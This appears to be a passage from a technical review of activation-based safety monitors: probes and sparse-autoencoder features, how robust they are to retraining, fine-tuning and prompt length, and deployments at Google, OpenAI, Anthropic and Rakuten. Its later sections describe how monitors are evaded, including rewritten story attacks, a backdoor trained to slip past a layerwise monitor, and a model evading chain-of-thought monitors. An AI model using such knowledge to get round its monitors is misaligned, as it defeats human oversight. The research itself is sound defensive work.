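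In a dictionary of about 1 million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on an automated measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. The new texts do not seem to explain these failures. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

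Most features did well, but the more features a monitor uses, the more likely it is to include a poor one. If 16 of these interpretable features are drawn at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. A feature that misses half the harmful training examples will usually have a smaller gap between its class averages, so choosing features with labelled data should lower this risk, but only for the kinds of wording in that data.

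Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries. It fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million, so the typical feature failed to activate on about twice as many matching texts. The same trend appeared in seven types of autoencoder. Feature absorption is one known cause. At a given width, dictionaries with more active features per token had slightly higher sensitivity.

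These averages may be too favourable for safety monitoring. Tian and colleagues excluded features that appeared fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens of general text, and features that often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. In the widest dictionaries, these two rules removed 79% of the features, which could easily include one for a rare kind of harm.

### Retrained dictionaries

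Autoencoder training starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can produce different features. This does not affect a monitor already in use, because it can keep the encoder weights for its features. But a developer who replaces the dictionary may want to keep the same features, along with the descriptions people have already checked.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured how many features reappear when a dictionary is retrained from a new random start. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, with three runs at each of three sparsity settings. They counted a feature as stable if both other runs contained a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

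With 64 active features per token, 64.2% of features were stable, compared with 55.7% at 128 and 3.4% at 256. These settings describe the dictionary, not the number of features a monitor reads. At 256, 69% of the features never activated, and even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. This setting is also unusual because Pythia-70M's activations have just 512 numbers, so 256 active features is hardly sparse.

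If a monitor read 16 typical features at the most stable setting, about ten of them would, on average, reappear in both other dictionaries. This estimate may be too high, because all the runs used the training data in the same order, which probably makes their features more alike. Lim and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

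A developer can partly predict which features will reappear without training several dictionaries. With 64 active features per token, six statistics from a single run predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.869. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable. The matches seem genuine, since matched features responded to the same tokens with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates showed almost no correlation.

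When a feature does not reappear, the concept it detected may still be readable from other features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, a feature counted as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions closely matched those of the same reference feature.

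| Type of autoencoder | Shared at 5 million tokens | Shared at 25 million | Shared at 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Accuracy changed far less for monitors that read the single best feature. In some configurations, dictionaries trained on less data even did slightly better than the reference. A developer who selects features again with labelled data can expect similar accuracy, but someone has to inspect the new features from scratch. Copying the old monitor by finding each feature's nearest counterpart would be risky. In one moderately aligned pair, the feature from the dictionary trained on less data responded to medical terms, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

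### Updated models

Developers also change the model itself. They may quantize it (store its weights at lower precision to save memory) or fine-tune it on new examples. A monitor trained on the original model's activations then receives activations from the changed model.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen dense probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after 12 kinds of update. The benchmark has 2,520 cases, each a combination of model, monitored property, update, layer and training run. The cases are far from independent, because there are only two models and the five training runs use overlapping data, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cases.

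Quantization did little harm. The median loss of AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantization, and no probe fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning did much more harm. All the fine-tuned versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. In 43% to 54% of these cases, AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and in about 14% it ended up below 0.70. Large losses were most common when the model was already quantized before fine-tuning, although the same quantization did almost no harm by itself.

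The damage also depended on the property, as the table shows for all updates together.

| Monitored property | Cases losing at least 0.05 AUROC | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful request | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situation | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Unsafe prompt versus safe lookalike | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

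The high-stakes probes lost little AUROC but lost 12 percentage points of recall at a low false-positive rate. Duan's high-stakes examples came from templates, so this result may not carry over to real conversations.

No comparable benchmark exists for few-feature monitors, but three studies examined what happens to the features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of the features at one layer. A monitor could fail badly if it depended on those features, but might be unaffected if it read none of them. *DLM-Scope* (2026) examined a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked words over several steps. An autoencoder trained on the base version worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as one trained specifically for it, except at the deepest layer tested.

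*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) shows that an autoencoder can still reconstruct a model's activations well after an update even when many of its features have stopped responding. The researchers pruned Gemma 3 1B by setting the smallest half of its weights to zero. The existing autoencoder still explained about 92% of the variance in activations, down from 99%, but the average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. A monitor would lose the contribution of any feature that stopped responding. Wanda, a different pruning method, reduced reconstruction quality less at the same level of pruning.

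### Repairing a monitor after an update

Duan found that fine-tuning usually moved the monitored information instead of erasing it. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Training them requires labelled examples, so Duan also tested less demanding repairs, ordered by how much they require.

The cheapest one runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learns a map A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activation:

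z = w·(Ax′) + b

The options that take more work are to recalibrate the scores, train a small classifier on a few labels, or retrain the whole probe. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and the unlabelled map repaired the other 111. When Duan paired the old and new activations at random, the resulting map made the probes worse, so the correct pairing was essential.

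The standard for success was lenient, but the most fragile monitor, the probes for personal information, far exceeded it. These probes had an AUROC of 0.855 before the updates and 0.853 to 0.861 after the repair. An operator would still have to check the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

If A is a matrix, the repair adds no computation at run time, because w·(Ax′) equals (Aᵀw)·x′ and the developer can store Aᵀw as the new weights. The same calculation works for each feature's encoder direction in a few-feature monitor, so the repair could in principle restore the original features without retraining the dictionary, though Duan did not test this.

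A developer also has to decide which monitors to check first. Duan trained a model to predict the loss from information available before the update, such as the layer, the property and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the monitors could be rechecked, using these predictions to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than the comparison methods.

### Probes that use anchor examples

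Another approach is to build a monitor that depends less on one model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of 300 to 600 example texts, which they call anchors. For anchor i, with activation a_i, they compute the angle

r_i = arccos(x·a_i / (‖x‖ ‖a_i‖))

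and train a linear classifier on the list of angles. Two models may use entirely different numbers to represent a text, but if they place the same texts close together, the angles will be similar. The main version of the method joins the activations from every layer before computing the angles, so there is no need to decide which layers of two models correspond.

Only this monitor's final classifier is compact. With 300 anchors, the classifier has 301 values, fewer than a dense probe on a single layer. But in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the stored anchor activations contain about 39 million numbers.

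Within a single model, anchored probes detected unsafe replies nearly as well as dense probes, with an AUROC of 0.949 versus 0.965 on the BeaverTails dataset and 0.875 versus 0.886 on Toxic-chat. Bakker and Louizos then applied each probe to a different model without retraining it. They chose which model's probe to use by testing the candidates on other models for which they had labels. AUROC on the new model averaged 0.864 on BeaverTails and 0.836 on Toxic-chat, which preserved about 85% of the improvement over guessing.

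In a related test, the monitored model judged whether its own reply was safe, and a small neural network used the angles to predict the correct answer. Moving the network to a new model reduced recall more than AUROC. On BeaverTails, AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.840, while recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 61%.

Anchored probes also degraded less after fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. Dense probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 of AUROC, while anchored probes that joined six layers lost 0.001 to 0.042. Recomputing the angles with the updated model did not consistently help.

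Much of the benefit could come from combining layers rather than from the anchors, because anchored probes that read one layer at a time did worse than dense probes in the larger model. The comparison did not include a dense probe that read all six layers together, which would have tested this.

The losses of the dense probes are also a reason not to exempt any monitor from checks. The prompts came from XSTest, which Duan also used for the most stable of the four monitors, so a property that survives one set of updates may not survive another.

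Some transfers between models failed completely. Anchored probes trained to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model's own activations reached 0.787, so the activations contained information that the transferred probes did not detect. Discovering this failure required labelled examples from the new model, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

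## Reports from deployed systems

A monitor in daily use faces many kinds of distribution shift at once. Users paste in whole codebases, hold long conversations and try new jailbreaks, but nearly everything they send is harmless. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to build monitors for Gemini that could handle these conditions. Their findings informed the monitors that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

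### Google's test for Gemini

The monitors flag prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. Kramár and colleagues trained them on only 3,175 examples: 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that build up to an attack. All the training texts were short, although Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Activations for prompts that long do not fit in the training chips' memory, and including such prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

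The researchers tested the monitors on nine sets of prompts, most of them unlike the training data. Two sets contain ordinary traffic. One has short prompts, and the other has prompts padded with code repositories to an average of over 900,000 tokens. Two more contain "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or a conversation about security that never turns malicious. The five attack sets contain short attack prompts, attacks buried in long code, conversations that escalate over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

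To compare monitors on one scale, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates with the same weights they used to choose thresholds. The published scores match the formula

E = (50A + 5M + 2H) / 57

where A is the average false-positive rate on the two ordinary sets, M is the average share of attacks missed in the five attack sets, and H is the average false-positive rate on the hard negatives. A monitor that never flags anything has an error of 500/57, or 8.8%, so a useful monitor has to score well below that.

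### Pooling a very long text

The designs differ mainly in how they pool token scores. The simplest one gives each token a score s_t = w·x_t and takes the mean over all n tokens:

z = (1/n) Σ s_t

Suppose harmless tokens score −1, a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores +3 per token, and the monitor flags any text with a mean score above zero. The mean is +1 in a prompt of 100 tokens, so the monitor catches the passage, but −0.8 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so the monitor misses it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is −0.9998, compared with −1 for a harmless text. No threshold could reliably separate the two, because the mean scores of ordinary texts differ by much more than 0.0002.

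Taking the maximum token score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on longer prompts. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 100 tokens, 1% with 1,000 tokens and 99.99% with 900,000 tokens.

A moving average is a compromise that gives recent tokens more weight:

m_t = α s_t + (1 − α) m_{t−1}

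The monitor then uses the highest value of m_t in the text. With α = 0.5, however, one stray token can still trigger it. If a token scores +5 after a long run of −1s, the moving average jumps to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.

Google's other designs use a small neural network that compresses each activation x_t into a list of 100 numbers, y_t. Ten "heads", each with its own weights q_h and v_h, then score the tokens, and the monitor adds up their results. In an attention probe, each head takes an attention-weighted average of its token scores over the whole text, where q_h determines how much each token counts and v_h determines its score.

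Attention reduces dilution but does not eliminate it. If a head gives each of the 50 harmful tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, those tokens receive 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 5% in a prompt of 900,000.

The design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax replaces the average with each head's maximum:

z = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

The probe they selected for further experiments, the "max of rolling means", instead takes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one:

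z = Σ_h max_t [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) (v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]

Here j runs over the ten tokens ending at t. With equal weights within the window, one stray token at +5 among nine at −1 gives −0.4, which is below the threshold. Ten harmful tokens at +3 still give +3, however long the surrounding text is. The probe can run while the model processes the text, because each head only has to store its last ten tokens and its highest average so far.

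This monitor takes little compute to run but has many weights. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, it would have about 420,000 weights, roughly 100 times as many as a dense linear probe.

### What the pooling rule changed

The table shows error rates in percent for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify each text. The mean and moving-average probes are linear.

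| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Max of rolling means | 0.7 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
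| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 75.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |

The results closely match the arithmetic. The mean-pooled probe missed 99% of the long attacks, and the attention probe missed 88%. MultiMax caught almost all of them but flagged 8% of ordinary long prompts. The moving average missed few attacks of any kind but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. Its overall error of 8.63% is barely better than having no monitor, mainly because it also flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts.

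A probe that pooled scores by taking the maximum of rolling means missed only 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, even though it was trained without long examples. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a slightly lower overall error of 2.38%. Pooling can therefore substitute for long training examples when the shift is only in prompt length.

Some of these percentages come from small samples. The figures for harmless security conversations are consistent with a test set of only 61, so the selected probe's true false-positive rate there could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. The researchers also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. After they accounted for luck in this selection, the selected probe still beat the mean, moving-average, attention and MultiMax probes in over 99% of simulated comparisons.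 Its performance was indistinguishable from that of a probe found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search system. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at a form of maximum pooling.

The ranking of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash depends on the error formula. Kramár and colleagues first used a formula that gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With thresholds set for that formula, the selected probe had an error of 0.88% and Flash had 1.32%. They later raised the weight to 5 because a monitor could have a low error under the earlier formula despite a very high miss rate. Under that formula, the selected probe missed 70% of the story attacks.

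Even with the final formula, the selected probe missed 42% of these attacks. Flash missed 21% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%. The researchers counted an attack only if another model judged Gemini's response at least as harmful as one from a version without safety training, so the rewriting had not simply made the requests harmless.

Giving the attacking model feedback over ten turns worked no better than ten fresh attempts. Improving the attacker's instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every request were equally vulnerable, ten attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some requests resist repeated attempts more than others.

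### How a cascade makes a weak monitor useful

In the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 conversations, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate caught 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raised about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose this classifier is a language model, which is expensive to run on every conversation.

An operator could first screen the conversations with a probe that has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, which would be unacceptable in a monitor that blocked users. The probe would send the language model 95 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the two classifiers make independent errors, the language model would catch about 86 of the harmful conversations and raise only 50 false alarms. Compared with running the language model alone, the operator would lose about four detections, remove 95% of the false alarms and run the language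 model on 5% of the traffic.

It is important that the two classifiers make independent errors, because if both mistake the same security questions for attacks, more false alarms survive the second check. An attack that the probe misses never reaches the language model, so the probe's threshold has to favour recall.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. The language model corrects both false alarms and misses among the uncertain prompts, but the probe's confident errors remain. The best combination sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the share is about 3% in an appendix to the study. At 8%, the language model costs about a twelfth as much as it would if it checked every prompt.

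Combining the probe with Flash was also more accurate than using Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. However, the uncertainty ranges for most of these combinations overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. Flash also outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

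*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's production system, which also uses a cascade. An alarm from the low-compute stage leads to a closer check instead of a refusal.

### Rakuten's personal-data detector

Google's probes read raw activations. The main deployed case in favour of sparse-autoencoder features comes from Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agent before processing them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed a detector for this information with Rakuten and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the detector's success.

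The detector runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the agent's main model and reads Llama's activations at layer 12. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features processes them, and a classifier then labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The team could not train on customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it trained on synthetic text and tested on real messages in English and Japanese.

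The team tried logistic regression, random forests and boosted decision trees on both features and raw activations. Random forests worked best on features and boosted trees on raw activations. The team also tested attention probes on both inputs and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, for comparison.

On real messages, the feature-based random forest had higher recall than the raw-activation and attention probes, and its recall dropped less from its level on synthetic text. It matched DeBERTa when a detection had to mark the exact boundaries of a name or address, but DeBERTa did better when marking half the tokens was enough.

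Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96% for the detector, compared with 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to find personal information. The difference mainly shows the value of training on labelled examples, which the prompted model did not have. The detector cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, at comparable accuracy. Probes on raw activations save as much, because running Llama accounts for nearly all the cost.

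The result differs from those of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Smith and colleagues, who found that features usually did worse under shift. Goodfire suggests several reasons. The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in those studies. The detector labels individual tokens rather than whole prompts. Its dictionary has eight features for each number in the activation, while earlier studies mostly used 32, so it may split concepts less. Much of the text is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On English text alone, features had no advantage over raw activations, at least on data like the training data.

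The choice of classifier may also have favoured features over raw activations. A decision tree splits on one input at a time, so it is better suited to features, which may each stand for a concept, than to raw activations, where a concept is spread over many numbers. The team also tried logistic regression on raw activations, so the choice of classifier cannot fully explain the main result. It is a bigger concern in the tests with deliberately mislabelled training data. Features also did better there, but nearly all the classifiers were random forests.

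The Rakuten detector's random forest can use any of 32,768 features, so it is not a few-feature monitor, and Goodfire does not report how accuracy changes with fewer. The detector also has to run an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on every message because it does not reuse the main model's activations. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning a small model is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a company can add many more detectors to the same Llama model at negligible cost.

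### Other monitors in use in 2026

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two models in its GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these classifiers monitor for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. When one triggers, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. A false alarm therefore usually delays the answer briefly. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

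Activation classifiers also help select which conversations go to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's policies. Older topic classifiers run alongside them, and a flag from either type sends the conversation to the reasoner. The smallest model, Luna, uses only the topic classifiers.

OpenAI reports recall for this whole system on a deliberately difficult test set.

| Area | Prompts | Generated text | Overall |
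|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that the system caught a case in either the prompt or the generated text, the two checks miss many of the same cybersecurity cases. If their errors were independent, their combined recall would be about 95%, but adding the prompt check to the generation check raises recall by less than one percentage point. The figures do not separate the activation classifiers' contribution from that of the older classifiers and the safety reasoner, and they do not include a false-positive rate. In a later account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI partly credits the activation classifiers for an improvement in its defences against cyber abuse.

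These systems monitor for misuse by people. To detect misbehaviour by the model itself, OpenAI relies heavily on reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for such misbehaviour whenever the deployed model uses tools. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade chain-of-thought monitors when researchers instructed it to. In September 2026, Axios quoted the company as naming activation monitoring among the ideas it might integrate to make up for this (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

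Anthropic has also monitored internal activations on training transcripts at large scale, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. An outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes an automated pipeline that flags transcripts with activations in the 99th percentile. A percentile cutoff is useful for finding transcripts worth reading, but it is not a calibrated alarm, because some transcripts will always be in the top 1% even if nothing is wrong. *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, reports that Anthropic addressed misuse of the released model by using probe classifiers for three categories of cybersecurity activity and restricting access to vetted partners.

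Public descriptions of safeguards often don't make clear whether they read activations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers that run over Claude's inputs and outputs in real time, which could mean reading the text, the activations or both. Anthropic says that when the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 raise an alarm, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the request were refused. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that Fable's safeguards respond about 5% of the time, a rate that few services could accept if every alarm blocked the user.

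### Running a monitor while serving a model

The activations a deployed monitor reads also differ slightly from those it was trained on, because servers process requests in batches of varying size and often at lower numerical precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes under such changes and found the differences harmless when the input text stayed the same. Developers can therefore train a probe on prompts under one configuration and use it under another.

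Calculating a probe's score takes little work, but moving activations out of the main computation can slow a server down. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies activations to a separate buffer and exports them in the background. The system added 0.4% to 6.8% to processing time for batches of stored requests and about 6% on average for live ones. Existing tools added 2 to 15 times as much delay. A probe that runs beside the model and outputs one number avoids most of this transfer, but storing activations for later inspection requires it.

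### What companies do not publish

None of these reports gives a monitor's recall on live traffic, which is very hard to measure. In the service with 1,000,000 conversations, a monitor with 90% recall misses 10 of the 100 harmful ones. If staff read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, they would find an average of 0.1 missed cases. Companies can instead look for misses with other classifiers or investigate suspicious accounts, but these methods find only the cases they are good at detecting.

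The test sets have a similar limitation because they are private. OpenAI's set combines borderline cases from real traffic, synthetic examples and conversations that its investigators had already identified. Google used its own traffic and attack prompts written by its experts. Privacy and security are good reasons not to release such data, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests, check the labels or compare two companies' monitors on the same conversations. OpenAI also withheld parts of its internal safeguards report that might help attackers.

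Accuracy on a test set does not show that acting on a monitor's alarms helps. Gao points to research in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could reduce an agent's success rate when its warnings triggered interventions. A company could measure the effect of interventions by acting on alarms for a random half of its traffic, but it would have to deliberately let some dangerous requests through.

Published failures are also rare, because companies have more reason to describe monitors they launched than ones they abandoned. No developer discussed here reports deploying a monitor that reads only a few features. Companies may have tried such monitors and found them too inaccurate, or they may never have tried them because dense probes already worked well enough and needed little compute.

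## Tests against deliberate evasion

Most of the tests so far used fixed sets of prompts, but a determined attacker keeps changing an attack until it works. Google's test imitated this by having another model rewrite attacks, and the selected Gemini probe missed 42% of the rewritten ones. Reading more layers or features makes a monitor harder to evade only if a single change to the prompt doesn't defeat them all.

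### Anthropic's all-layer probe

Anthropic built the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after two broad kinds of attack got past its older classifiers in testing. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others disguised the model's answer. The new classifiers therefore judge each answer together with the request. Disguising answers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

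One of the new classifiers is a dense probe that reads the joined activations of every layer of the guarded model. To keep a single unusual token from causing an alarm, training averages the probe's token scores z_t over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In use, the probe replaces the window with a moving average, which requires storing one number instead of 16.

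The second change concerns the training labels. Each label describes a whole conversation, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared paragraph towards 50%, because half of its labels say "harmful". Anthropic instead weights the training error at each token by

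a_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

so that the tokens with the highest scores count most. If 99 positions score −4 and one scores +3, that one position receives 92% of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless conversation, one confident false alarm dominates the error, which suits a system where a single alarm can stop the answer.

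The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude. They used only attempts by people who had contributed nothing to the training data, and set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse, as did probes without the smoothing or the weighted loss.

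The all-layer probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the text, and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifier. By the paper's figures, an all-layer probe needs 377,000 operations per token, while a small external model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

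The people who wrote the recorded attacks were trying to get past other classifiers and could not adapt their attacks to the new monitor. The advantage of reading every layer may therefore reflect better accuracy on difficult prompts more than resistance to evasion.

### More layers against an attacker who knows the monitor

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tests a monitor against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The monitor measures how the last prompt token's activation changes from each layer to the next. It compares these changes with those on 200 harmless examples, scores each layer by how unusual its change is, and combines the scores into one.

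The attacker in this test controls the model's training and implants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The attacker also penalises the model whenever the trigger raises the monitor's score. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that got past the monitor in Llama-3-8B, for three kinds of trigger and increasing penalties. It compares the full monitor with a version that reads one layer.

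| Penalty | Single word: all layers | Single word: one layer | Longer phrase: all layers | Longer phrase: one layer | Instruction: all layers | Instruction: one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 97.0 | 2.0 | 98.5 | 0 | 35.0 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 90.0 | 4.0 | 97.0 | 76.5 | 100 |

The all-layer monitor was much harder to evade than the one-layer monitor, though at the highest penalty it missed 76.5% of the prompts with an instruction trigger. The comparison probably understates its advantage, because the attacker's penalty directly targeted only the all-layer score and the one-layer monitor still failed.

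This is the clearest evidence that a larger monitor can be harder to evade, but it covers one model and one hidden behaviour. The monitor also flagged about 12% of harmless prompts in the main tests on this model, far more than a deployed service could refuse. Raising the threshold to flag fewer of them would let more attacks through, and the study doesn't show whether reading every layer would still be an advantage.

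### Combining monitors that make different mistakes

Anthropic could also make its system harder to evade by adding a second classifier. The benefit depends on how often the two classifiers make the same mistakes. If their errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, averaging their scores shrinks the typical error by a factor of

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Suppose two classifiers each score attacks two standard deviations above the threshold on average, and random errors cause each to miss 2.3% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the two scores lowers the miss rate only to 1.8%. With a correlation of 0.4, it falls to 0.8%.

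On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger external classifier's scores than the smaller external classifier's scores did. Noise in the probe's scores could lower the correlation, but this is an unlikely explanation because the probe was more accurate than the smaller classifier. The probe probably picks up different signals, even though all three learned from similar data, because it reads the guarded model's activations while the external classifiers process the text themselves.

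Averaging the probe's score with that of the larger external classifier gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair, clearly lower than averaging the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, which usually makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well. They also tested a cascade that calls the external classifier only when the probe's score is high. The cascade stopped more attacks than the external classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

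An attacker who works against both classifiers will look for prompts that both of them miss, so their errors may be more correlated under attack than on recorded attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied this problem for safeguards that can each block a prompt. If the two safeguards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks, the share that gets past both is

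p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is now the correlation between their misses. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 6.4% if ρ is 0.6.

The researchers attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. Two were dense probes that each read one layer, and another was a guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters. They used an automated search to optimise prompts for 100 harmful requests against each safeguard separately, and repeated this three times.

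For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, correlations between successful attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so even two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Accounting for these differences in difficulty lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. The experiment therefore cannot show that any pair shares a weakness, and it does not show that their errors are independent.

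Alotaibi and Ahmed used separate prompts for each safeguard, so their correlation measures whether the same requests succeed against both. Anthropic's comparison instead measures whether two classifiers rank the same recorded conversations similarly. Neither predicts what happens when an attacker targets two safeguards at once. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combined safeguards, more attacks succeeded than the separate results implied, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

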